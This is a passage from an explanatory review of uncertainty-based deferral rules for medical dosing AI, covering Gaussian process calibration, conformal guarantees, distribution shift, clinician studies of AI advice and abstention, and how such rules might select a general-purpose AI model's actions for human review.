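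When there are few patients, holding some out for calibration leaves even fewer to fit the GP. Jaber and colleagues therefore adapt Jackknife+, which scores each patient with a GP fitted to all the others. The guarantee is weaker, since a 90% target ensures only 80% coverage, but actual coverage is usually close to the target. Pion and Vazquez tested this version on mathematical functions with two to six inputs, using 20 noise-free observations per input. The table shows some of their results. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated and actual interval coverage over all levels, in percentage points.

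| Function and kernel | Width of GP's 90% interval | GP's calibration gap | Width with Jackknife+ | Gap with Jackknife+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park, rough kernel | 0.072 | 25 | 0.034 | 4 |
| Hartmann 6, rough kernel | 0.68 | 14 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Becker, very smooth kernel | 0.0064 | 24 | 0.013 | 11 |
| Goldstein–Price, very smooth kernel | 29,000 | 11 | 45,000 | 8 |

The correction narrowed the intervals where the kernel was too rough and widened them where it was too smooth. In a separate example, Pion and Vazquez tried many random hyperparameter values and found none that calibrated the GP perfectly. Jackknife+ came closer without making the predictions less accurate.

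### Nineteen held-out patients

The guaranteed 90% is an average over all the groups of patients that the hospital might have held out, but a hospital has only one such group. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, show that the coverage a single group produces follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. With 19 held-out patients and a 90% target, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is

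√(18 × 2 / (20² × 21)) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. There is a 42% chance that the true coverage is below 90%, and an 8% chance that it is below 80%. The standard deviation falls to 3 points with 100 held-out patients and 0.9 points with 1,000.

A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 patients. With 18, k would be 19, but there is no 19th score, so the method returns an infinite interval. With 19, k is also 19, so the largest score sets the width for every patient.

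Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a stricter guarantee, in which the modeller chooses k so that coverage reaches a set minimum with a set confidence. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage with 100 held-out patients, the modeller uses the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. With 19 patients, even the largest score ensures only 85% coverage at that confidence. Reaching 90% takes 29 patients, and reaching 95% takes 59. A hospital that will calibrate its system only once should prefer this guarantee, despite the wider intervals, because the weaker one holds only on average over many calibrations.

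### Who is deferred after the stretch

If clinicians have time to review 20% of cases, the rule defers the 20% with the largest variance. Multiplying every standard deviation by 1.5 leaves the same patients in that group. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) finds that recalibrating a classifier without changing the order of cases does little to improve the choice of which to accept. Scores that draw on richer features or several different models help more, because they can reorder the cases.

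When the threshold is fixed, stretching the standard deviation can change which cases the rule defers. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.5 multiplies the variance by 2.25, so a threshold of 0.5 on the new variance is equivalent to a threshold of 0.22 on the original. If the rule instead uses the chance that the AI's dose is better, an 87% chance falls to 77%, and a rule with an 80% threshold defers. But the hospital would be estimating the stretch from prediction errors at single doses and applying it to the difference between two doses. No held-out patient took both doses, so the hospital can't measure the error in the predicted difference.

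Correct average coverage can also hide overconfidence among the accepted patients. In Rivera's simulations, the squared error in the middle of the data was up to 4.3 times the stated variance. Suppose the ratio is 4.3 for the half of patients with the lowest stated variance and 1 for the rest, and the errors are Gaussian. Widening every interval to 2.7 stated standard deviations on each side of the prediction gives 90% coverage overall, but 81% for the first half and 99% for the second. If the rule accepts the first half and defers the rest, overall coverage reaches 90% only because the intervals for the deferred patients are too wide.

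A simple improvement is to fix the threshold first, then calibrate using only the held-out patients whom the rule would accept. The guarantee then applies to accepted patients, but still only on average. Conformal methods can't guarantee coverage for particular inputs without further assumptions, as *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) notes.

Patients of rare types remain the hardest to protect. If 5% of patients are of a rare type, there is a 38% chance that a group of 19 held-out patients includes none of them. The hospital could calibrate each type separately, but it would need at least 19 held-out patients of the rare type to get a finite 95% interval, which means holding out about 380 patients in all.

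### Changing the variance itself

Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, keep the GP's mean but take the interval width from a second GP with its own hyperparameters. They choose these hyperparameters to make the intervals on held-out cases as narrow as possible while still containing the target share of outcomes. Because the length-scales can change, this method can also change how patients rank by interval width, which the usual conformal methods cannot do.

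The new method produced much narrower intervals. On the Boston house price data, the average width of a 95% interval was 7.4 for the original GP, 1.4 after ordinary rescaling and 0.76 with the new method. On the concrete strength data, the widths were 11, 2.5 and 0.93. The paper reports a calibration error over many confidence levels instead of the coverage of these 95% intervals. For house prices, this error was 0.041 for the original GP and about 0.003 for both corrections. If the outcomes were standardised, as is usual, an interval that ignored the inputs would be only about 3.9 wide, so the original GP was a weak baseline. Rescaling is a more informative comparison, and the new method roughly halved its interval width with almost the same calibration error.

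Narrower intervals don't necessarily make a better deferral rule. Capone and colleagues present it as an advantage that their intervals widen less at points far from the data, but a deferral rule most needs a large variance at those points. If all the held-out patients have healthy kidneys, the tuning could again produce a long length-scale for kidney clearance, and the model would then treat a patient with failing kidneys as similar to the patients in its data.

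The method also tunes its length-scales and its stretch on the same held-out patients. Capone and colleagues state a guarantee close to the usual conformal one, but the standard proof requires the modeller to fix the scoring formula before using those patients. With twelve length-scales and only 19 patients, the method could easily overfit to those patients. A hospital should check the result on another group of patients.

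*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* changes the shape of the distribution instead. One of its methods replaces the bell curve with a more flexible curve fitted to the GP's standardised errors. This would suit the piperacillin model, which had many small errors and a few very large ones. But the intervals still scale with the GP's standard deviation, so the ranking of patients by uncertainty stays the same.

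### Weighting for input shift

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the conformal guarantee to new patients whose characteristics differ from those of the held-out patients. Each held-out score gets a weight:

weight = frequency of such cases among new patients / frequency among held-out patients

For continuous inputs, the frequencies are probability densities. The hospital can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell new patients' records from old ones, which doesn't require new outcomes. The method also assumes that new patients respond as earlier patients with the same inputs did.

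Weighting the held-out patients could in principle correct for the shift that a recommender causes. Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 10 of 100 held-out patients, and the AI will recommend it for half of all new patients, who are otherwise similar. Held-out patients on the high dose get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the others get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, for a total of 100. A new patient on the high dose adds another 5, with an infinite score because the outcome is unknown. A 95% interval must cover 95% of the total weight of 105, or 99.75. Leaving out the held-out patient with the largest score would reduce the covered weight to 99.44 or less, so the interval has to be based on that score.

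If only 5 of the 100 had taken the high dose, each would have a weight of 10. The new patient would then account for 9% of the total weight, and the interval would be infinite. A hospital can treat an infinite interval as a deferral, which is sensible for a dose that few patients have taken. For a continuous dose, though, the AI recommends one exact amount for each patient, and the ratio has no finite value. The hospital would have to group similar doses and treat them as the same.

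Large weights are a problem even when the interval is finite, because they reduce the effective sample size. In the first example, the weighted scores are worth about 36 unweighted ones by the usual formula, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping large weights makes estimates less variable but generally biases them.

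*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) tested these methods on seven engineering datasets. It started with test cases from the same conditions as the training data, then used cases concentrated in less familiar conditions, and finally cases beyond the training range or from a new regime. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals.

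| Method | Same conditions | Moderate shift | Worst subgroup, moderate shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Conformal GP | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Conformal trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Weighted conformal trees | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of cases answered |

The conformal GP did well under moderate shift, even for the worst subgroup, because its intervals widen as the GP's variance rises. Under severe shift, its coverage depended heavily on the kernel. Choosing the kernel by validation on the training data cut coverage from 100% to 54% on ship engine data and raised it from 25% to 72% on building heating data. A hospital therefore can't use data from familiar patients to determine which kernel will suit unfamiliar ones.

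The weighted method kept its coverage mainly by declining to answer, returning an infinite interval for 85% of cases under severe shift. Better weights would not have helped much. When Lawal and colleagues used the exact weights for moderate shift, the method declined 28% of cases, compared with 26% using estimated weights, so it declined mainly because there were too few relevant cases. When the method did answer, its intervals were not always reliable. On data about the strength of older concrete, it answered only 3% of cases, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

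### New outcomes for response shift

Weighting can't correct a response shift, because the weights depend only on the inputs. One of the datasets came from a pollution sensor on an Italian city road. Lawal and colleagues fitted models to readings from before December 2004 and tested them on the winter that followed. On any one input, at most 1.6% of the new readings were outside the earlier range, but cold weather and sensor ageing had changed how the readings related to the true pollution. The GP's 95% intervals had only 69% to 74% coverage in each month from December to March, and the conformal version did about as badly. Tests on earlier readings had not revealed the problem.

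Even with new outcomes, interval coverage is a slow way to detect such a change. If a new drug formulation lowers the average outcome by 0.5 and the noise variance is 1, coverage of the 95% intervals falls only from 95% to 92%. A hospital would need about 400 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need about 25 if it tracked the average signed error instead.

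Once the hospital knows when the response changed, conformal prediction can produce a new 95% interval from 19 outcomes recorded after the change. But the interval would still be centred on a prediction that is 0.5 too high. The hospital also has to correct the prediction, and until it has enough outcomes to do so, it should defer to a clinician for every patient on the new formulation.

### Testing a rule before use

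A hospital can test a deferral rule on past patients before using it. The test should use patients treated later than those in the training data, or at another hospital, because a random split hides shifts. All measurements from one patient must stay on the same side of the split. Lawal and colleagues tested the equivalent mistake on jet engines by calibrating on other readings from engines already used in training. The conformal GP's coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 91%, and from 91% to 80% in the worst subgroup.

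The main result to report is the error among accepted cases at each acceptance rate. The hospital ranks the test patients from most to least certain, then calculates the error for the first 10%, the first 20% and so on. If the rule is no better than deferring at random, the error is about the same at every rate. Rabanser and Papernot give the lowest possible error at each rate for a classifier with a given overall accuracy. If the AI is right for 80% of patients, a perfect ranking gives no errors up to an acceptance rate of 80%, and an 11% error rate at 90%.

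For warfarin, the hospital could count a first dose as an error if it differs by more than 20% from the patient's eventual stable dose. For radiotherapy, the hospital can test only the predictions for doses that patients received, not the recommendations.

The hospital should draw a separate curve for each subgroup, because deferring more cases can raise the error on the accepted cases for some subgroups. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted patients' annual medical costs. As the model accepted fewer cases, its error fell for women, who were the majority in the data, but rose for men.

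They reproduce the effect with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The noise variance is 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂ for the 90% of people in the majority and 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂) for the minority. Accepting every case gives an average squared error of 0.125 in both groups. The overall variance mostly reflects the majority, so the rule tends to accept cases with a low X₂, where the minority's noise is highest. Accepting the 20% of cases with the lowest overall variance cuts the majority's error to 0.052 but raises the minority's to 0.144. Accepting the 20% with the lowest X₁ instead gives both groups an error of 0.085, but the average error across everyone is higher than when ranking by overall variance.

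Shah and colleagues prove that this can't happen if people with the same inputs have the same average outcome and the same variance in every group. Their proof covers rules based on the scatter of outcomes. A threshold on posterior variance needs the same check, because posterior variance is the same for everyone with the same inputs, regardless of group.

The last step is to bound the rate of serious failures among accepted cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the hospital needs enough clean cases to make this chance 5% or less:

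n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. If one case is a failure, the 5% bound takes 93 cases. The lung radiotherapy system accepted the AI's dose for 35 patients. Even if those had been new patients who were treated at the AI's dose and had no failures, the hospital could have ruled out only failure rates above about 8%.

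Only accepted cases count towards the 59. At the lung system's acceptance rate of 52%, the hospital would need about 114 test patients. To get 59 accepted cases from a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients, it would need nearly 2,300. The hospital must also set the threshold before seeing the results. If it tries ten thresholds and keeps any that pass, each needs 104 clean cases instead of 59 to keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5%.

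These numbers assume that future patients resemble the test patients. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) relaxes this assumption for input shift, provided that responses to the same inputs stay the same and there is a known limit on how much more common any type of case can become. Its method approves the rule only if it can certify a low enough error rate among accepted cases. If no type of case becomes more than three times as common among the accepted cases, their failure rate can at most triple. Keeping it below 5% then means showing that it is below 1.67% in the test, which takes 179 cases without a failure.

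## Do clinicians decide better when the system defers to them?

Testing only the accepted cases leaves out the patients whom the rule defers to a clinician. Deferring helps those patients only if the clinician chooses a better dose than the AI would have, and learning-to-defer methods make this comparison. Kompa and colleagues argued that medical AI should be able to say "I don't know", so that an expert takes a second look. Whether the second look helps depends on how people behave when a system defers a case to them, which only experiments with people can settle.

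### Clinicians and the AI's radiation dose

The closest evidence on dosing comes from a 2025 study by Niraula and colleagues, who watched clinicians use ARCliDS, the successor to the GP system for lung radiotherapy. Thirteen physicians and residents from two American cancer centres took part. Nine chose doses for the same eight lung cancer patients, and eight chose doses for the same nine liver cancer patients, with four clinicians assessing both diseases. This gave 72 decisions on each disease.

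For each patient, the clinician first studied the scans and the treatment plan alone and chose a dose per session for the rest of the treatment. The software then displayed the AI's dose, the predicted chances of tumour control and of complications across the range of doses, and error bars for both predictions. The clinician then chose again. Each time, clinicians rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

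| Result | Lung | Liver |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after seeing the AI's advice | 57% | 47% |
| Correlation between the size of the change and the initial gap from the AI's dose | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between trust in the advice and agreement with it | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Single-rater consistency, alone | 0.135 | 0.163 |
| Single-rater consistency, with the AI | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| Correlation between confidence and closeness to the standard dose, alone | 0.15 | 0.32 |
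| The same correlation with the AI | 0.09 | 0.48 |

Most changes went towards the AI's dose. Two of the nine lung clinicians made no changes. One of them wrote that several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose, which made the recommendations hard to believe. The same clinician had no such objection for liver cancer, and cut one patient's dose from 7 to 4 Gy per session after seeing the AI's recommendation of 4.2 Gy.

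The correlation between trust and agreement is less informative than it looks. Niraula and colleagues built the trust score from four questions worth five points in total, and agreeing with the AI's dose earned two of those points, so some correlation was certain. The other lung clinician who changed nothing had the full trust score for every patient.

Confidence was higher near the standard dose, but for lung cancer this correlation was statistically significant only after excluding the two clinicians who never changed a dose.

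Some clinicians remarked, with good reason, that the error bars for lung complications were suspiciously small. The bars showed the standard error of five models' average, which is the spread between the models divided by √5, so they were less than half as long as the spread itself. Training more copies of the model would shorten them further, even without data from more patients. The bars also can't include any error that all five models share.

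Nobody knows whether the second doses were better than the first, because each real patient received only one dose. The AI's own predictions suggest very little gain. Niraula and colleagues scored each changed decision by the predicted chance of control without complications, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average improvement was 0.001 for lung and 0.006 for liver. The patients also came from the AI's training data, so its predictions were probably more accurate than they would be for new patients. The software always displayed its recommendation, however uncertain, so the study is evidence about how clinicians treat advice with error bars, and only indirectly about deferral.

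### Deferring to one clinician

For deferral, the most troubling numbers in the table are the consistencies of the unaided clinicians, since an unaided clinician is who gets a deferred case. Single-rater consistency is

variance between patients / (variance between patients + remaining variance)

after removing each clinician's general tendency to prescribe high or low. For lung cancer, then, differences between patients explain only 13.5% of the variation in dose. The other 86.5% is disagreement about particular patients.

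Suppose, in the clinicians' favor, that the right dose for each patient is the average that a very large panel of such clinicians would choose. One clinician's expected squared error is then 0.865 of the total variance. If every patient instead gets the same dose, the panel's average across all patients, the expected squared error is 0.135 of the total variance. Averaging clinicians' doses for each patient gives a smaller error than this only with at least seven clinicians.

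This calculation is tentative. With eight patients, the 95% interval for the consistency runs from about zero to 0.51, and at the top of that range one clinician does about as well as the uniform dose. Consistency is also low whenever the patients in a sample need similar doses, even if the clinicians are good. Adapting the dose in mid-treatment is not yet standard practice, so these clinicians had no shared convention, and they worked from a web page without colleagues to consult. Still, a hospital that defers to whoever is on duty can't assume that the patient will receive a known standard of care. On these figures, the average of three clinicians has a consistency of 0.32 and the average of all nine has 0.58, so there is a case for sending deferred patients to a small panel.

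The clinicians agreed with each other more when they saw the AI's advice, although the intervals before and after overlap widely. This does not show that their doses were better, because nine people who see the same recommendation will move closer together even if it is wrong. But if the agreement is worth having, hiding the AI's dose when the system defers would lose it for those patients. Kompa and colleagues did not intend abstention to hide the output, which the system could still display with a warning.

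### Patients unfamiliar to the clinician too

A rule based on posterior variance sends the clinician unusual patients, some of whom are difficult only for the model. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a patient whose organs are a mirror image of the normal arrangement. A program that locates organs on a scan should be very uncertain about this patient, but a doctor can quickly recognize the arrangement.

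The lung system would often defer for different reasons. Its inputs include immune proteins in the blood and measures of texture on PET scans, and Niraula and colleagues note that clinicians don't currently use some of these measurements. If the variance is high because a protein level is far outside the range of past patients, the clinician has no experience with that protein to draw on. The hospital's doctors have also largely learned from the same patients who are in its records, so a type of patient who is rare in the records will usually be rare in the doctors' experience too.

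The liver results suggest that when the system defers, the clinician would return to the standard dose, where confidence was highest. That may well be sensible, but the hospital would then be using a fixed fallback dose, and it could study the results of that dose directly instead of crediting them to clinical judgement. Deferral would be more useful if the system also gave the reason. ARCliDS already plots each of the patient's measurements against those of past patients, and a clinician who can see that only the protein measurement is unusual may decide to repeat the test.

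### Telling people that the AI has abstained

Most evaluations of deferral are simulations. Researchers collect the decisions of people working alone and the AI's decisions on the same cases, then combine the two according to the rule. This assumes that people who know the AI has abstained decide as they would without an AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The cases described real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each has its own treatment, so clinicians made three decisions per patient. Everyone worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. For half of the clinicians, the AI displayed all its predictions. For the others, it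 withheld those likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones for realism, so the system screened out errors far more reliably than any threshold on variance would. The table shows the results for decisions on which the AI was wrong, plus the few on which it was correct but hidden.

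| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment | Difficulty (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% | 1.17 |
| AI's prediction displayed | 50% | 55% | 41% | 1.20 |
| AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% | 1.27 |

(The middle columns give the share of patients without the condition who were treated for it, and the share with the condition who were not.)

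Deferral removed the extra unnecessary treatments that the wrong predictions had caused, but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training could help, although the experienced group also contained more physicians and more older clinicians.

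In the comparison with no AI, the unaided cases always came first, and missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups afterwards, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the rise. The comparison between the two groups doesn't have this problem. In that comparison, hiding a wrong prediction instead of displaying it raised accuracy by about five points and made no difference to missed treatments.

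Nobody has repeated this experiment with doses, which are not yes-or-no decisions. If the same thing happened, clinicians might take a deferral as a warning against aggressive treatment and prescribe too little. Underdosing a tumour could be as harmful as the error the rule was meant to prevent.

### Which cases people receive

The mix of deferred cases can also affect the person who decides them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. This is desirable if those are the hard cases, but the radiologist then sees an unusual mix of patients.

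Pesenti and colleagues tested whether an unbalanced mix of cases affects people's decisions by asking 226 participants to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They did worse on the common kind, whereas airport screeners tend to overlook the rare kind, apparently because they found a long run of identical answers hard to believe and switched. In the unbalanced groups, the longer the run before a switch, the more often the switch was wrong. If a dosing system sent a clinician ten patients in a row who all needed a reduced dose, the clinician might give the eleventh a higher dose just because the run seemed too long. The researchers suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be unbalanced, but they did not test such a warning.

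These participants were lay people looking at galaxies, and most of this literature has the same limitation. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 of 22 studies of how people rely on AI used lay users or crowd workers.

Deferral has produced its best results in tasks where the AI's confidence is a fairly good guide to whether it is right. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) describes an image-sorting experiment in which accuracy was highest by far when the AI passed the images it was unsure of to people. People did much worse when they chose which images to delegate, because they misjudged their own ability.

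Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar result for fact-checking, with a method that a hospital could copy for diagnoses. They measured how often people classify a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability that it is true. If the AI gives 95% and its probabilities are calibrated, leaving the decision to the AI is right 95% of the time. If people who see that figure are right only 88% of the time, asking them lowers accuracy. When the AI gives 55%, it does little better than chance alone, and asking people improves accuracy a lot.

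The best policy was to let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's probability made no detectable difference. With full automation ruled out, people did better with the AI's probability than without it, but they gave too much weight to their own impressions and put in less effort when the AI was confident. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the researchers substituted probabilities from a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy still sent some statements to people, but far fewer, and its estimated accuracy was barely higher than the AI's alone. The benefit of deferring can therefore shrink as models improve, so a hospital that replaces its model should measure that benefit again.

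### Workload and over-reliance

A deferral rule can also fail by deferring too much. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a test on images of the digestive tract in which the model was 68% accurate when it decided every case. Raising accuracy to 85% meant keeping only the quarter of cases with the least uncertainty and sending the rest to experts. Even in the cases it kept, the model found only 61% of the abnormalities. A hospital using this system would still have most of its old workload and would risk missing abnormalities in the cases the model handled.

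An AI's abstentions may make the remaining work feel lighter, at least for some people. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which 455 lay participants each made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI withheld advice on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two. Because the abstentions were random and the advice was always sound, any difference between the groups came from how people reacted to an AI that sometimes withheld advice.

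Participants' reactions to abstention depended on how expert they thought they were. The most self-assured 30% or so accepted 53% of later advice with abstention and 38% without it, and rated their mental burden about a fifth lower with abstention. The rest accepted slightly less advice after abstentions (68% against 73%, a difference that could be due to chance) and reported no reduction in burden. Self-assured participants who received advice every time grew tired of it. Abstention prevented this but did not increase enthusiasm for the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the lighter burden, but they estimate that it accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points.

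Doctors probably resemble the self-assured group, so they may be more willing to accept a dosing system's recommendations if it sometimes withholds one. This helps only if the recommended doses are right. Hidden confounding and response shift produce wrong doses with low variance, so the rule would pass them to the clinician, who may be more likely to accept them because the system deferred on other cases.

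Clinicians don't reliably catch such errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents read breast images alongside AI estimates that were sometimes deliberately wrong. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Choosing a dose is also a management decision.

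### Knowledge that doesn't change the decision

Suppose the clinician does know something that the AI doesn't. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that this is not enough to justify a review. Residual expertise is whatever a person can add to the AI's prediction. It has value for the patient only if it would change what the hospital does. They proved, and checked the proof by computer, that

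value of asking = average, over the clinician's possible answers, of (expected reward of the best action after the answer − expected reward of keeping the AI's action)

Suppose a patient has a 40% predicted risk of a toxic reaction, and the choice is to keep the dose or reduce it. A clinician's examination will change the estimated risk to 25% or 55%, with equal probability. If both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, the hospital should reduce the dose when the risk is above 50%, so the AI alone would keep it. If the examination raises the risk to 55%, keeping the dose has an expected loss of 0.55 and reducing it 0.45. The examination therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.10 half of the time, which makes it worth 0.05. Now suppose a missed reaction is five times as bad as an unnecessary reduction. The dose should then be reduced whenever the risk is above one in six. The risk is above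 that level before the examination and after either result, so the examination is worth nothing, even though it is just as informative.

The researchers looked for this effect in five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays. When false alarms and missed diseases were penalized equally, the readings that improved the prediction most also tended to be worth the most (correlation 0.48). When a false alarm was penalized five times as heavily as a missed disease, only 7 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and disease had any case worth reviewing. The table shows the gain in average reward from reviewing 20% of the cases, chosen in four ways.

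| Costs | By estimated value of asking | By closeness to the decision threshold | By model uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.076 |
| Missed disease five times worse | 0.191 | 0.189 | 0.149 | 0.109 |
| False alarm five times worse | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Uncertainty here means a predicted probability close to 50%, not a GP's posterior variance. This measure works well when both kinds of error are weighted equally, because the decision threshold is then also 50%, and it does worse as the threshold moves away from that. Posterior variance is unrelated to the threshold, so it could do even worse. A formula, not the radiologist, combined each reading with the AI's prediction, so the gains show what review could achieve if people used both sources perfectly. The experiments on abstention give little reason to expect that they would.

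One answer from defenders of deferral is that the theorem concerns a finite list of actions, whereas a dose can vary continuously. If the loss is the squared distance from the ideal dose, any information that moves the estimate also moves the best dose. A clinician whose opinion shifts the estimate by 1 mg up or down, with equal chances, reduces the expected squared error by exactly 1 mg². Under that loss, predictive gain and decision value are the same. This answer doesn't apply to the lung radiotherapy system, which only chooses between the AI's dose and the physician's.

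A stronger answer is that the theorem assumes the AI's probabilities are correct. A case may look far from any threshold only because the AI's probability is wrong. The formula then gives no value to the clinician's objection, just when it is most useful. Shah, Mandal and Azhar acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to such errors. In a simulated test, they shifted the log-odds of the AI's prediction by 1, and about half of the cases in which review was worthless then appeared to be worth reviewing. They did not count the cases worth reviewing that then appeared not to be, which would matter more for safety.

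The theorem also assumes that the available actions and the harm assigned to each outcome are fixed. A clinician who talks to the patient may learn that she is a singer and would accept a higher risk of recurrence to protect her lungs, which changes the harm assigned to each outcome. The clinician can also order another test or postpone the decision, neither of which was on the AI's list.

Finally, patients may want a doctor involved whether or not that changes the dose. In the survey experiment reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, people were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a medical visit if a clinician took part. But they were 25 points more likely to choose one if the AI performed as well as a specialist, and 32 points more likely if it performed better.

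## Can the same rule decide when a general-purpose AI model needs human review?

Clinicians can now describe a patient to a chatbot and ask for a dose. General-purpose models also do many other jobs, from writing software to controlling robots, and people can't check all their output. A GP could help choose what to check. It can take the numbers inside the AI model as inputs instead of a patient's characteristics, and its variance flags some unfamiliar tasks. But a few dozen labelled cases cover very little of what such a model does, and the GP's fit goes out of date when the AI model or its behaviour changes.

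### Language models that recommend treatment

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with failing kidneys. Six researchers put the same questions to every chatbot between July and September 2025, and each researcher also questioned one chatbot three times. The study compared the doses with a consensus from the published literature. In the table, variation is the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest.

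| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Average variation between repeats | Responses that acknowledged uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude | 69% | 108% | 100% |
| Copilot | 69% | 126% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 263% | 33% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 469% | 0% |
| Gemini | 28% | 248% | 33% |

These versions are more than a year old, and newer models may well be more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem shown in the last column. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its responses and ChatGPT in none, so a rule that deferred whenever a chatbot acknowledged uncertainty would defer every case for Claude and none for ChatGPT. Disagreement between repeated answers is more useful. A hospital could ask the same question three times and defer whenever the doses differ, which would catch an unstable answer but not one that is wrong every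 time.

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks its cases by confidence. It reads clinic notes on children with epilepsy in Uganda and suggests which drugs to prescribe, but not the doses. A language model proposes three drug combinations for a past visit, compares them with the doctor's prescription, and updates a written memory with lessons that recur across visits. Fifteen rounds of this produce fifteen versions of the memory. The system keeps the five that perform best on other patients and combines their recommendations by vote, counting 0.85 for a first choice, 0.11 for a second and 0.04 for a third. If four of five equally weighted versions rank a combination first and the other ranks it second, the system's confidence in that combination is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or 0.70.

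In one group of patients, the top suggestion matched the doctor's prescription at 70% of visits. The match was 90% for the most confident half, which leaves 50% for the rest. In a second group, whose records weren't used for training, the match was 75% overall, 95% for the confident half and 55% for the rest. The confidence score therefore ranked suggestions usefully after training on only 50 patients. However, matching the doctor doesn't prove that the prescription was right, and Rajesh and colleagues point out that the system may also learn local limits such as which drugs are available. They chose the thresholds on the test data, so a clinic would have to set its own in advance. The confidence score also comes from votes among five versions of the system rather than from a GP, so a very unusual child gets a high score if all five happen to agree.

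### What the Gaussian process would use as input

A GP computes similarity from numbers, but a clinic note is text. A hospital could extract fields such as age and weight, but the variance would then not depend on anything else in the note. It could instead use the language model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes the text. A typical model produces several thousand activations at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word).

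The designer has to choose which layer and token to take activations from, just as a hospital chooses which patient variables to record. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) found that activations from the token the model generated gave better uncertainty scores than an average that also included the question. The rest of the dosing rule has a fairly direct counterpart in a general-purpose model.

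| In dosing | In reviewing a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| The patient's characteristics and the dose | Activations as the model reads a task and proposes an action |
| The outcome of treatment | A reviewer's label, such as acceptable or unacceptable |
| Past patients | Past tasks that reviewers have labelled |
| The clinician chooses the dose | A person reviews the action |
| A new drug formulation or laboratory assay | Retraining, or a change in the model's behaviour |

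Labels are easier to get than treatment outcomes in one respect, because a reviewer can often judge an action before it takes effect and compare it with alternatives. But if people review only the deferred cases, the accepted ones never get labels, and the GP can't learn from its worst errors, the bad actions it accepted. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of accepted actions. If one accepted action in 100 is bad, a random check of 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

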